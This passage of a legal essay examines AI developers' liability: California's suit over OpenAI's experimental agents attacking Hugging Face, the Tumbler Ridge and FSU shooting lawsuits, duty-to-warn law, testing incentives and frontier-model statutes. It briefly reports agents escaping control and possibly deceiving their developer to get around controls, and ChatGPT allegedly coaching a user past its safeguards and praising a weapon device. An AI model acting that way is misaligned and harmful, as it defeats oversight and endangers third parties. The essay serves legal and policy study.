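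He also alleges that OpenAI told his investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference is useful evidence for his claim that OpenAI misled the public, unless the two figures count different things.

Product liability law fits this incident poorly. The agents ran on experimental models OpenAI was using internally, and Ramakrishnan lists internal use among the situations that product liability may not cover. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but the claim would belong to Hugging Face, not the state. Public nuisance law lets the state ask a judge to remove a danger to the community.

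What a company knew can matter in a nuisance case too. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), the California Court of Appeal required proof that companies had promoted lead paint for use inside homes when they actually knew it was hazardous, but accepted circumstantial evidence of that knowledge. Bonta may need to prove less, because OpenAI ran the dangerous tests itself, whereas the paint companies sold a product that other people applied. OpenAI could argue that a two-and-a-half-day attack in July is not a continuing nuisance. Bonta answers that the testing continues and that similar incidents have since come to light.

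The civil penalties could be small. Bonta seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the entities would owe at most $400,000 combined. Counting a violation for every customer who heard a misleading promise would produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to end the practices.

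OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In a statement that Smalley (2026) quotes in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company said it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its rivals. But if every laboratory has identified the problem, the next incident is harder to call unforeseeable.

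### Whether lawsuits punish candour

Plaintiffs can quote executives' public warnings against them, which gives executives a reason to keep quiet. If courts treated every warning as an admission that the executive knew of the risk, executives might stop giving warnings, and the public would lose information from the people who understand the technology best.

This objection seems weaker than it sounds when applied to general warnings. Such warnings prove so little in an injury case that an executive would gain little by staying silent, and securities law already requires companies to tell investors about important risks. Judges can also exclude evidence that would prejudice jurors far more than it would inform them, and a prediction of human extinction is an obvious candidate for exclusion in a trial about one chatbot user. The objection is much stronger for test results because they can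 prove much more. Ramakrishnan worries that fear of liability will discourage developers from looking for new risks and disclosing them.

### Liability for a catastrophe

Legal scholars disagree about how much the law should depend on what a developer knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that today's AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so rules that depend on intention could leave harm from AI unpunished. They recommend objective standards, which measure conduct against what the law expects of a reasonable person. Under these standards, constructive knowledge is usually enough.

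Ramakrishnan also co-wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a primer for developers and policymakers on existing law. In his 2026 article, he defends negligence as the main basis of liability for advanced AI, partly because it takes account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Under that rule, Hugging Face could sue over the attack without first finding out what OpenAI knew about its test environment. He still concludes that liability alone is inadequate, and that governments or independent experts must check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

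The law professor Gabriel Weil gives liability a larger role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejected an argument by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. But he also thinks current law cannot handle the worst risks. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters so large that nobody could compensate the victims, and a developer has little reason to fear a judgment it could never pay.

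Weil's solution is to charge for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. Suppose releasing an AI agent creates:

- a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $100 million; and
- a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident costing $20 million.

To make the developer bear the whole expected loss from the disaster, a court would have to award $1 billion in punitive damages, 50 times the compensation, whenever the smaller accident happened. At nine to one, the highest single-digit ratio, the award would be only $180 million, so the constitutional limits on punitive damages are a serious obstacle.

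Weil would allow these damages even if nobody at the company had been malicious or reckless. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) summarises a February 2026 talk in which he combined them with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities. An executive's state of mind would matter much less under this scheme. But somebody would still have to estimate the chance of disaster, and the developer's own tests and forecasts would be the obvious place to start. Amodei's 25 per cent could then cost Anthropic far more than it does under current law, which would make the objection about candour much stronger.

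*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes capped strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents that do not involve a product. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer. American law on nuclear accidents is broadly similar. Insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most kinds of AI harm seen so far, but not catastrophes, which is consistent with Anthropic's warning to investors.

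Ramakrishnan's proposal is the easiest of these for a court to adopt, because many courts already have a similar rule for products that malfunction. Weil's deals with a larger problem, but it depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. In the example above, if the true chance of disaster were 1 in a million, the right award would be $10 million instead of $1 billion.

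## Knowledge that a particular user is dangerous

A company learns about its product's risks from safety tests and risk reports, but it can also learn that a particular customer may be dangerous. The maker of a kitchen knife knows that knives can kill, and can design and label them accordingly. If a customer tells a shop assistant that he wants a knife to hurt his brother, the assistant also knows that a particular person may be in danger.

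A business that supplies a customer it knows to be dangerous can be liable for the harm that customer causes. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), Florida's highest court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a man it knew was drunk, who then shot his former girlfriend. It is much less clear when a business must also tell the police. Dozens of lawsuits against OpenAI raise that question. The company banned a ChatGPT user over conversations about gun violence but did not report her, and eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

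### Strangers and patients

American law generally imposes no duty to control a stranger or to report that he is dangerous. Someone who overhears a murder plot on a bus and tells nobody is generally not liable to the victim's family, even if the plot sounded convincing. The main exception is for special relationships, such as the one between a prison and its inmates. The California Supreme Court extended this exception to therapists in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

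In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

The court let Tatiana's parents sue the therapists. Justice Tobriner wrote that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they determine that a patient is seriously dangerous, or if they should have determined it under the standards of their profession. The campus police had also heard about the threat, but the parents could not sue them for failing to warn. Knowing about the danger was not enough to create a duty, because the police had no special relationship with Poddar or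 Tatiana.

Justice Mosk agreed with the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. He would not have held anyone liable for failing to predict violence. In product liability terms, he would have required actual knowledge, while the majority accepted constructive knowledge.

California's legislature later limited the duty to cases where the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to follow *Tarasoff*. Florida now requires mental health professionals to tell the police about some specific threats.

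### The shooting at Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). Mother Jones (2026) reported that the company's leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account.

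Van Rootselaar opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also injured about 25 people. OpenAI says it discovered the second account only after the police had named her as the killer, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

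One of the injured was Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was shot while trying to lock the library door. Her family sued OpenAI in British Columbia in March, alleging that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

In late April, victims and their families filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in federal court in San Francisco. They sued there partly because they could recover more money. The families' Canadian lawyer said in Canadian Lawyer's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* that parents in British Columbia can recover "almost nothing" for the death of a child, whereas California compensates them for the loss of love and companionship.

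Students, teachers and others who had been at the school filed thirty more suits on 2 September. The province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press's *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September and says any money it wins will support the town, including helping to pay for a new school.

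### Whether OpenAI had to call the police

The families make two kinds of claim, which depend on different knowledge. They say GPT-4o was defective because it reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. As evidence that OpenAI knew of this hazard, they cite earlier attackers who had allegedly used ChatGPT, including a bomber in Las Vegas and a boy who stabbed people at a school in Finland. OpenAI may have learned something about its product from those cases, but they gave it no information about Van Rootselaar.

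The families also say that OpenAI should have reported her. This claim depends on OpenAI having had a duty to protect other people from her, and the families rely on *Tarasoff* to establish one. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, they argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising therapy without a licence, which created "a special relationship with certain users". They quote Altman's remark in July 2025 that young people in particular use it "as a therapist, a life coach".

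The comparison with therapy is partly right. People tell ChatGPT things they would tell a therapist, and OpenAI can read the conversations and close the account. But a therapist accepts a patient, meets him and has training in judging whether he is dangerous. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and doesn't meet them. If confiding in a chatbot is enough to create a special relationship, OpenAI has one with a large share of its users.

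The families may not need a special relationship. The California Supreme Court explained in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021) that this requirement applies to defendants who failed to protect someone from a danger they had not created. A defendant who made the danger worse owes an ordinary duty of care. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court held that a social website owed no duty to a man who died after buying heroin through it, because the site's features treated all messages alike and did not create the risk. OpenAI would find that argument harder to make because its own model wrote the replies.

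ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar could therefore matter as much as the reviewers' assessment of her. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, except passages about weapons and explosives. She called ChatGPT's responses "a central issue in these cases", according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Articles in Mother Jones this autumn, partly based on unnamed sources, had already claimed that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and told her how to get around its own safeguards. If the worst replies came from the second account, they are relevant to the design claim but not to what the reviewers knew in June 2025.

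OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, reportedly because they belong in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) adds that OpenAI says much of the evidence about causation is in Canada. This suggests that OpenAI will argue that other people also had chances to stop her. British Columbia replies that OpenAI made its decision in California.

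As of 5 December there was no reported ruling on those motions, and the order about the chat logs does not address whether OpenAI had a duty. A move to Canada would not make the answer clearer. *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* (Lee, 2026) explains that Canadian law can require people who create or control a danger to warn those at risk, but that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes such a duty.

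### What OpenAI admits and denies

OpenAI admits that it flagged and banned the first account, and that it considered telling the police but did not. In April Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". OpenAI had already told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its new rules, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

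These statements are limited as proof of liability. Altman apologised for a decision that everyone agrees the company made, but he did not say that the company had known an attack was coming or had a legal duty to act. Federal Rule of Evidence 407, which covers improvements made after an injury, probably prevents the families from using the company's new rules to prove negligence. The place of trial also matters, because British Columbia's Apology Act does not let plaintiffs use an apology to prove fault and the U.S. federal rules of evidence have no equivalent.

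The main factual dispute is who made the decision and why. In the September suits, the plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the safety staff. They say the decision came from the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him, and that Altman ratified it. They allege this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use when they do not yet have direct evidence.

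Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that it is "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said the investigators report to him, and that political and public relations factors played no part. He did not deny that some staff wanted to call the police.

The accounts also differ on what the reviewers thought. According to the March claim, described in Courthouse News' *Family claims OpenAI ignored warning signs ahead of Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting the police. According to press reports, about a dozen employees reviewed the account, but only some wanted to report it. OpenAI would look much worse if it overruled everyone who had read the conversations than if it settled a disagreement among them.

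The dispute about Lehane mainly concerns motive, because OpenAI's leaders apparently knew about the account whichever department made the decision. If they honestly thought the threat was not credible, they may have been negligent, but it would be hard to show conscious disregard. If they believed the safety staff and stayed silent to avoid bad publicity, a jury could well award punitive damages.

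### The Florida State University suit

The Florida State University shooting, which led to the state's criminal investigation of OpenAI, took place in April 2025, two months before OpenAI flagged Van Rootselaar. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on where and when he would find the most victims (Fortune, 2026). Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said, because it had happened before. Her allegation is about the product, since OpenAI could not have learned anything about Ikner from earlier attacks by other people.

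Joshi's lawyers make an argument for constructive knowledge. They say that Ikner's conversations, taken together, would have alerted "any thinking human", a phrase that News From The States quotes. They do not claim that any employee read the conversations, and they complain that ChatGPT never flagged them, according to The Star's *Family of Florida mass shooting victim sues OpenAI in US court* (2026).

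OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company says it could not have known about Ikner's plan and had no duty to give anyone a warning that might have stopped him. It found an account associated with him after the attack and says it "proactively" gave information to the police.

OpenAI's claim that it "could not have known" is open to challenge, because its software flagged Van Rootselaar's account only two months later. Joshi's lawyers can ask why the software missed Ikner's. OpenAI might answer that his questions looked harmless one at a time, or that it had improved the software in the meantime. Its argument about duty is stronger, especially because Florida courts have been reluctant to follow *Tarasoff*. But Joshi could cite the rule Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, that Florida law imposes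 a duty of care on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk.

### One real planner in 112 flags

The Florida suit assumes that flagging dangerous users would have been useful. How useful depends on how rare such users are. Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion users, and 1,000 of them are really planning an attack. The company's software catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 innocent users:

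- 1,000 planners × 90 per cent = 900 correct flags
- 999,999,000 innocent users × 1/10,000 = about 100,000 false flags

Only about 1 flag in 112 identifies an actual planner. The software rarely flags an innocent user, but innocent users outnumber planners by a million to one. A flag by itself is therefore poor evidence that the company knew a user was dangerous, even if an employee saw the flag and did not look into it. If the company sent every flag to the police, the police would investigate about 111 innocent people for each planner.

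Suppose employees then read the flagged conversations, recognise 90 per cent of the remaining planners and clear 99 per cent of the innocent users.

| Group | Planners | Innocent users | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Flagged by software | 900 | about 100,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Still suspected after human review | 810 | about 1,000 | 45 per cent |

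After human review, the chance that a remaining suspect is really planning an attack rises from under 1 per cent to 45 per cent. Review also changes the company's legal position. Judging threats is the reviewers' job, so what they read counts as the company's knowledge under the ordinary rule of imputation. It is less clear that an unread machine flag does. If a court extended *Tarasoff* to chatbots, a reviewer's conclusion that a user was seriously dangerous would be close to the "determination" that triggers a therapist's duty. Once reviewers have told a senior manager about the danger, the plaintiff can argue that the manager consciously disregarded it.

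At ten minutes a flag, about nine people could read all 100,900 flags in a year. Even if only 1 planner in 50 would go through with an attack, and each attack caused $50 million of harm, the expected harm per flag would be about $9,000. Under the Hand formula, that easily justifies ten minutes of a reviewer's time if review has a reasonable chance of preventing the attack. However, the formula only helps decide whether a company was careless, and a court reaches that question only if the company owed the victims a duty.

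These figures are invented, and real reviewers may do much worse. Experts in *Tarasoff* told the court that even therapists, who talk to their patients in person, cannot reliably predict violence.

### Privacy, and what a company takes on by monitoring

Even the careful reviewers in the example would send the police after more innocent people than planners. Some would be writing crime novels, and others would be describing violent thoughts that frightened them. OpenAI has argued that reporting users too often could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026), a page by Edelson PC, the law firm that represents the families. People who expect a police visit may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and some of them may have nobody else to talk to. Justice Clark similarly argued in his *Tarasoff* dissent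 that a duty to warn would discourage dangerous patients from seeking treatment, and so lead to more violence.

The *Tarasoff* majority accepted that confidentiality matters but concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". For chatbots, privacy is a very strong argument against reporting every flag, but a much weaker one against reporting a user when trained staff have read the conversations and believe that the user is going to kill people. About 1,800 referrals a year from a billion users is a modest intrusion on privacy if 810 of them concern people who really are planning to kill.

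The threshold for reporting a user to the police also matters. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, published in April, says that the company notifies the police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Both requirements protect innocent users, but requiring an imminent risk can also exclude someone who is planning months ahead. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the review, so the leaders could have been right that no attack was imminent but wrong not to report her. *Tarasoff* required a serious danger, but not an immediate one.

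The argument for holding companies responsible starts from the fact that only they could have seen these conversations. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes British Columbia's claim that OpenAI "stayed silent and assumed the risk" of what followed. The phrase is an odd fit, because lawyers normally use "assumed the risk" to describe a plaintiff who knowingly accepted a danger. The closest established rule is section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers people who take on a task that protects others and do it carelessly. They are liable if their carelessness increased the danger, if they had taken over another's duty to the victims, or if the harm happened because someone relied on them.

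That rule does not fit the Tumbler Ridge case well. The students and teachers probably did not know that OpenAI was monitoring anyone, so they could hardly have relied on it, though the families could try to show that somebody else did. OpenAI also had not taken over the police's job. The families' best argument may be that the ban made matters worse by moving Van Rootselaar to an account that no reviewer was watching. They say OpenAI's help page told banned users that they could register again immediately with another email address. OpenAI could reply that she would have been just as dangerous if it had never reviewed her account.

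A rule that monitoring creates responsibility would also treat OpenAI more harshly for reading Van Rootselaar's conversations than for missing Ikner's. A company could then reduce its liability by reading less. One solution is to hold companies responsible for what reasonable monitoring would have revealed, but that would push them to read far more private conversations. Lee suggests that British Columbia pass a law requiring companies to report such threats to the police. That would settle whether OpenAI has to report them, but if the law covered only threats that employees had already read, companies would still have a reason not to monitor conversations.

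## Laws that require safety testing, and whether liability discourages it

A company that can reduce its liability by reading fewer conversations might also avoid safety tests, because a bad result could cause it to lose a lawsuit. Whether skipping a test would save it money depends on which kind of knowledge the law requires for liability.

### What it costs not to test

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its new product has a hazard that would cause $100 million of harm. A test that is certain to reveal the hazard costs $1 million, and a complete fix costs $10 million. A company that tests always pays for the test, and pays for the fix if it finds the hazard:

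- $1 million + 20 per cent × $10 million = $3 million on average

A company that does not test pays only if the victims can win damages. If only actual knowledge counted, they could not, so not testing would cost the company nothing. If constructive knowledge counts, or if liability is strict, the company pays for all the harm whenever the hazard exists:

- 20 per cent × $100 million = $20 million on average

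Under an actual-knowledge rule, a company that cared only about its own costs would skip the test. Wilful blindness would not change this, because a company that puts the chance of the hazard at one in five does not believe the hazard probably exists. Under the other rules, testing would save the company $17 million on average.

Testing is still worthwhile even if most victims never sue, as long as the company expects to pay more than 15 per cent of the harm. Steven Shavell reached a more general version of this result in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). In his model, strict liability gives companies the right incentive to investigate, and so does negligence if courts consider what a company should have found out.

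Constructive knowledge, meaning what a company should have known, is enough for negligence and failure to warn. Companies therefore have little reason to fear that testing for risks will make them liable for compensation, though they have more reason to fear this for claims that require actual knowledge, such as fraud.

### When it still pays not to look

Small changes to the example can reverse the answer.

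| Situation | Average cost of not testing | Average cost of testing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Only actual knowledge counts | $0 | $3 million |
| Constructive knowledge counts, or liability is strict | $20 million | $3 million |
| Constructive knowledge counts, but a reasonable company would not have run this test | $0 | $3 million |
| Liability is strict, but the company has only $12 million | $2.4 million | $3 million |
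| Liability is strict, the fix leaves $10 million of harm, and a jury awards nine-to-one punitive damages because the company knew | $20 million | $23 million |

The third row matters for AI because developers invent many of their own tests. If a company's researchers think of a new way to expose a hazard and nobody outside the company has heard of it, a plaintiff can hardly prove that a careful developer would have used it. Strict liability removes this problem where the jury judges a design with hindsight, as in California, but not for failure to warn, because even there the risk must have been knowable.

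A company that cannot pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. In the example, any company worth less than $15 million would save money by not testing, even under strict liability. This problem is greater for start-ups than for the largest developers, unless the harm is catastrophic.

The last row describes the usual situation with AI models, where a fix reduces failures but doesn't eliminate them. Punitive damages have to be very high to change the decision. If they equal compensatory damages, testing and fixing costs $7 million on average, and the two choices cost the same when punitive damages are seven and a half times compensatory damages. Few juries would punish a company that heavily for finding a problem and removing 90% of it. Punitive damages are more likely to discourage testing at a company that doesn't expect to fix what it finds.

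The calculation also treats the company as a single decision-maker. An engineer who writes a blunt memo may have to defend it under oath years later, but gets no share of the money the memo saves the company. In 2014 the US road safety regulator disclosed a 2008 training presentation in which General Motors told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in reports. Staff were to write "does not perform to design" instead of "defect", and the phrases to avoid included "rolling sarcophagus". Anton Valukas, who investigated the ignition-switch recalls, found that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers did not want any.

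If this caution kept half of the hazards that testers found from reaching anyone who could fix them, the average cost of testing in the original example would rise from $3 million to $12 million. The company therefore has a good reason to want clear memos, even though the employees writing them have a reason to be vague.

### Evidence from hospitals, cars and drugs

Nobody seems to have measured how liability affects safety testing by AI developers. The closest evidence, from industries that have dealt with the same problem for longer, suggests that the threat of lawsuits leads to more testing.

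In *Defensive Medicine* (2019), the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber studied American military hospitals, where soldiers on active duty could not sue for malpractice but their families could. The hospitals spent about 5 per cent less on inpatients who could not sue, apparently in part because they ordered fewer tests, with no measurable effect on the patients' health. Malpractice is a form of negligence, so a doctor can be liable for missing what a competent doctor would have found. The study therefore supports the prediction that constructive knowledge encourages testing, but it also suggests that some of the extra testing is useless.

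Being open about mistakes does not necessarily lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when they were at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits and other contacts. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, so the programme probably did not cause the whole decline.

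The evidence that legal privilege encourages internal reviews is weaker. American states protect hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors from discovery, on the theory that doctors will otherwise refuse to criticise colleagues. In *State Medical Peer Review* (1999), the lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared states with stronger and weaker protections, and found no sign that stronger protections led hospitals to report more disciplinary action. Many states passed similar laws for environmental audits in the 1990s. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that factories in those states were no more likely to audit themselves than those elsewhere.

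John Graham reviewed several car safety improvements in a chapter of *The Liability Maze* (1991). He concluded that lawsuits had made some of them happen sooner, mainly through bad publicity, but that regulation, consumer demand and professional responsibility would probably have produced them anyway. If he is right, an AI developer may worry less about damages than about customers reading its memos in the news.

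Organisations do not always report what the law requires. In 2015 Honda agreed to pay $70 million in penalties, partly for failing to tell the road safety regulator about 1,729 claims of death or injury. Drug companies and universities must publish the results of many clinical trials on a federal website, usually within a year. In *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked more than 4,000 trials and found that only 41 per cent had met the deadline. The drug regulator had not yet fined anyone. Laws that require AI developers to report will probably depend just as much on enforcement.

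### The state laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois now require the largest AI developers to publish risk frameworks and report serious incidents. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger California bill, SB 1047. It would have let the attorney general sue developers that failed to take reasonable care against catastrophes. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, then turned to transparency requirements and whistleblower protection (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The result was SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025).

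New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
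| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Anonymous internal channel for staff warnings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results of their assessments whenever they release a new model. They can put this summary in a system card.

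SB 53 requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage these risks, according to a California State Assembly analysis. It does not dictate which tests to run, so a developer that promises little in its framework has little to comply with. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could.

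Compulsory disclosure also gives companies less reason to test their products, as Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), because they can't keep bad results to themselves. In their model, this problem disappears under strict liability, because the company pays for the harm whether or not it publishes the results. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring developers to describe their assessments in advance and then carry them out, though developers can still choose easy ones.

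These laws do not cover most of the injuries in current lawsuits. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Neither law requires a developer to test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face under California's definition of a critical safety incident. The attack injured nobody, so the duty to report would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls, and whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

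### What these laws put on paper

A critical safety incident report records when a company knew about a danger. California's reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that nobody had yet recognised it. Under the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*), the 72-hour reporting deadline can also start when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that has those facts cannot delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion.

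SB 53's rules on whistleblowers could matter more to executives. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risk report dangers anonymously, and must share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Executives do not receive reports that accuse them of wrongdoing, but the other officers and directors will find it harder to claim that a warning never reached them. The reports could help show what officers knew in a suit for punitive damages, and shareholders could call a warning in them a red flag that the directors ignored. If an officer never opened the reports, however, having received them would not by itself prove actual knowledge.

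The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois largely copied California's whistleblower protections, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog. The audits Illinois requires will create another kind of record. The auditor must identify serious departures from the developer's framework and recommend improvements, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. If a company rejected a recommendation and the predicted accident then happened, the report would be strong evidence against the company.

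California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so a journalist cannot get them from the state through a records request. An injured person's lawyers can still seek the company's own copy in discovery. Developers may remove trade secrets and sensitive details from what they publish, but they must keep the removed information for five years.

### Whether breach or compliance affects a lawsuit

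Only the state attorney general can seek the penalties in California's law. The New York and Illinois laws expressly rule out private suits for violations. California's law has no such clause, as WSGR Data Advisor points out, which leaves plaintiffs two possible arguments.

Plaintiffs could argue negligence per se, but in California the violation must have caused the kind of harm the law was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. A late incident report would rarely cause an injury, but failing to apply a promised safeguard might. A plaintiff who lost money could also try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, citing the violation as the "unlawful" practice, as the four nonprofits have done with other laws. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

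Complying with these laws is not a defence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both preserve people's existing rights to sue. Under the Restatement (Third), a product that breaks a product safety rule is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. If the product complies, the jury may consider that but can still find it defective. Compliance with SB 53 should carry little weight in an ordinary injury case, because a developer can comply without meeting any particular level of safety. Compliance with a demanding framework checked by independent auditors would be much better evidence of care.

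### The European Union's AI Act

Europe's rules come closer to requiring particular tests. The AI Act of 2024 imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

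These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large developer risks a far larger fine than under the American laws. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

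The AI Act counts a single death as a serious incident if an AI system led to it, even indirectly. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer should report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot might therefore require a report under EU rules but not under California law.

The Act gives injured people no right to damages, so they must sue under national law or the Product Liability Directive. Under the Directive, breaking a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that the product was defective. It is uncertain whether the duties for general-purpose models count as such requirements, because they govern what the developer does and do not specify how safe the model must be. American plaintiffs may still benefit from the Act, because although European officials must keep developers' documents confidential,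 a court in San Francisco can order OpenAI to hand over its own copies.

### Auditors and board committees under the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with President Trump on outside audits and "robust internal controls", a phrase that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes. The agreement had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has now promised to do three things by 31 December:

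- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor; and
- announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai calls the agreement's main weakness a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the question is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

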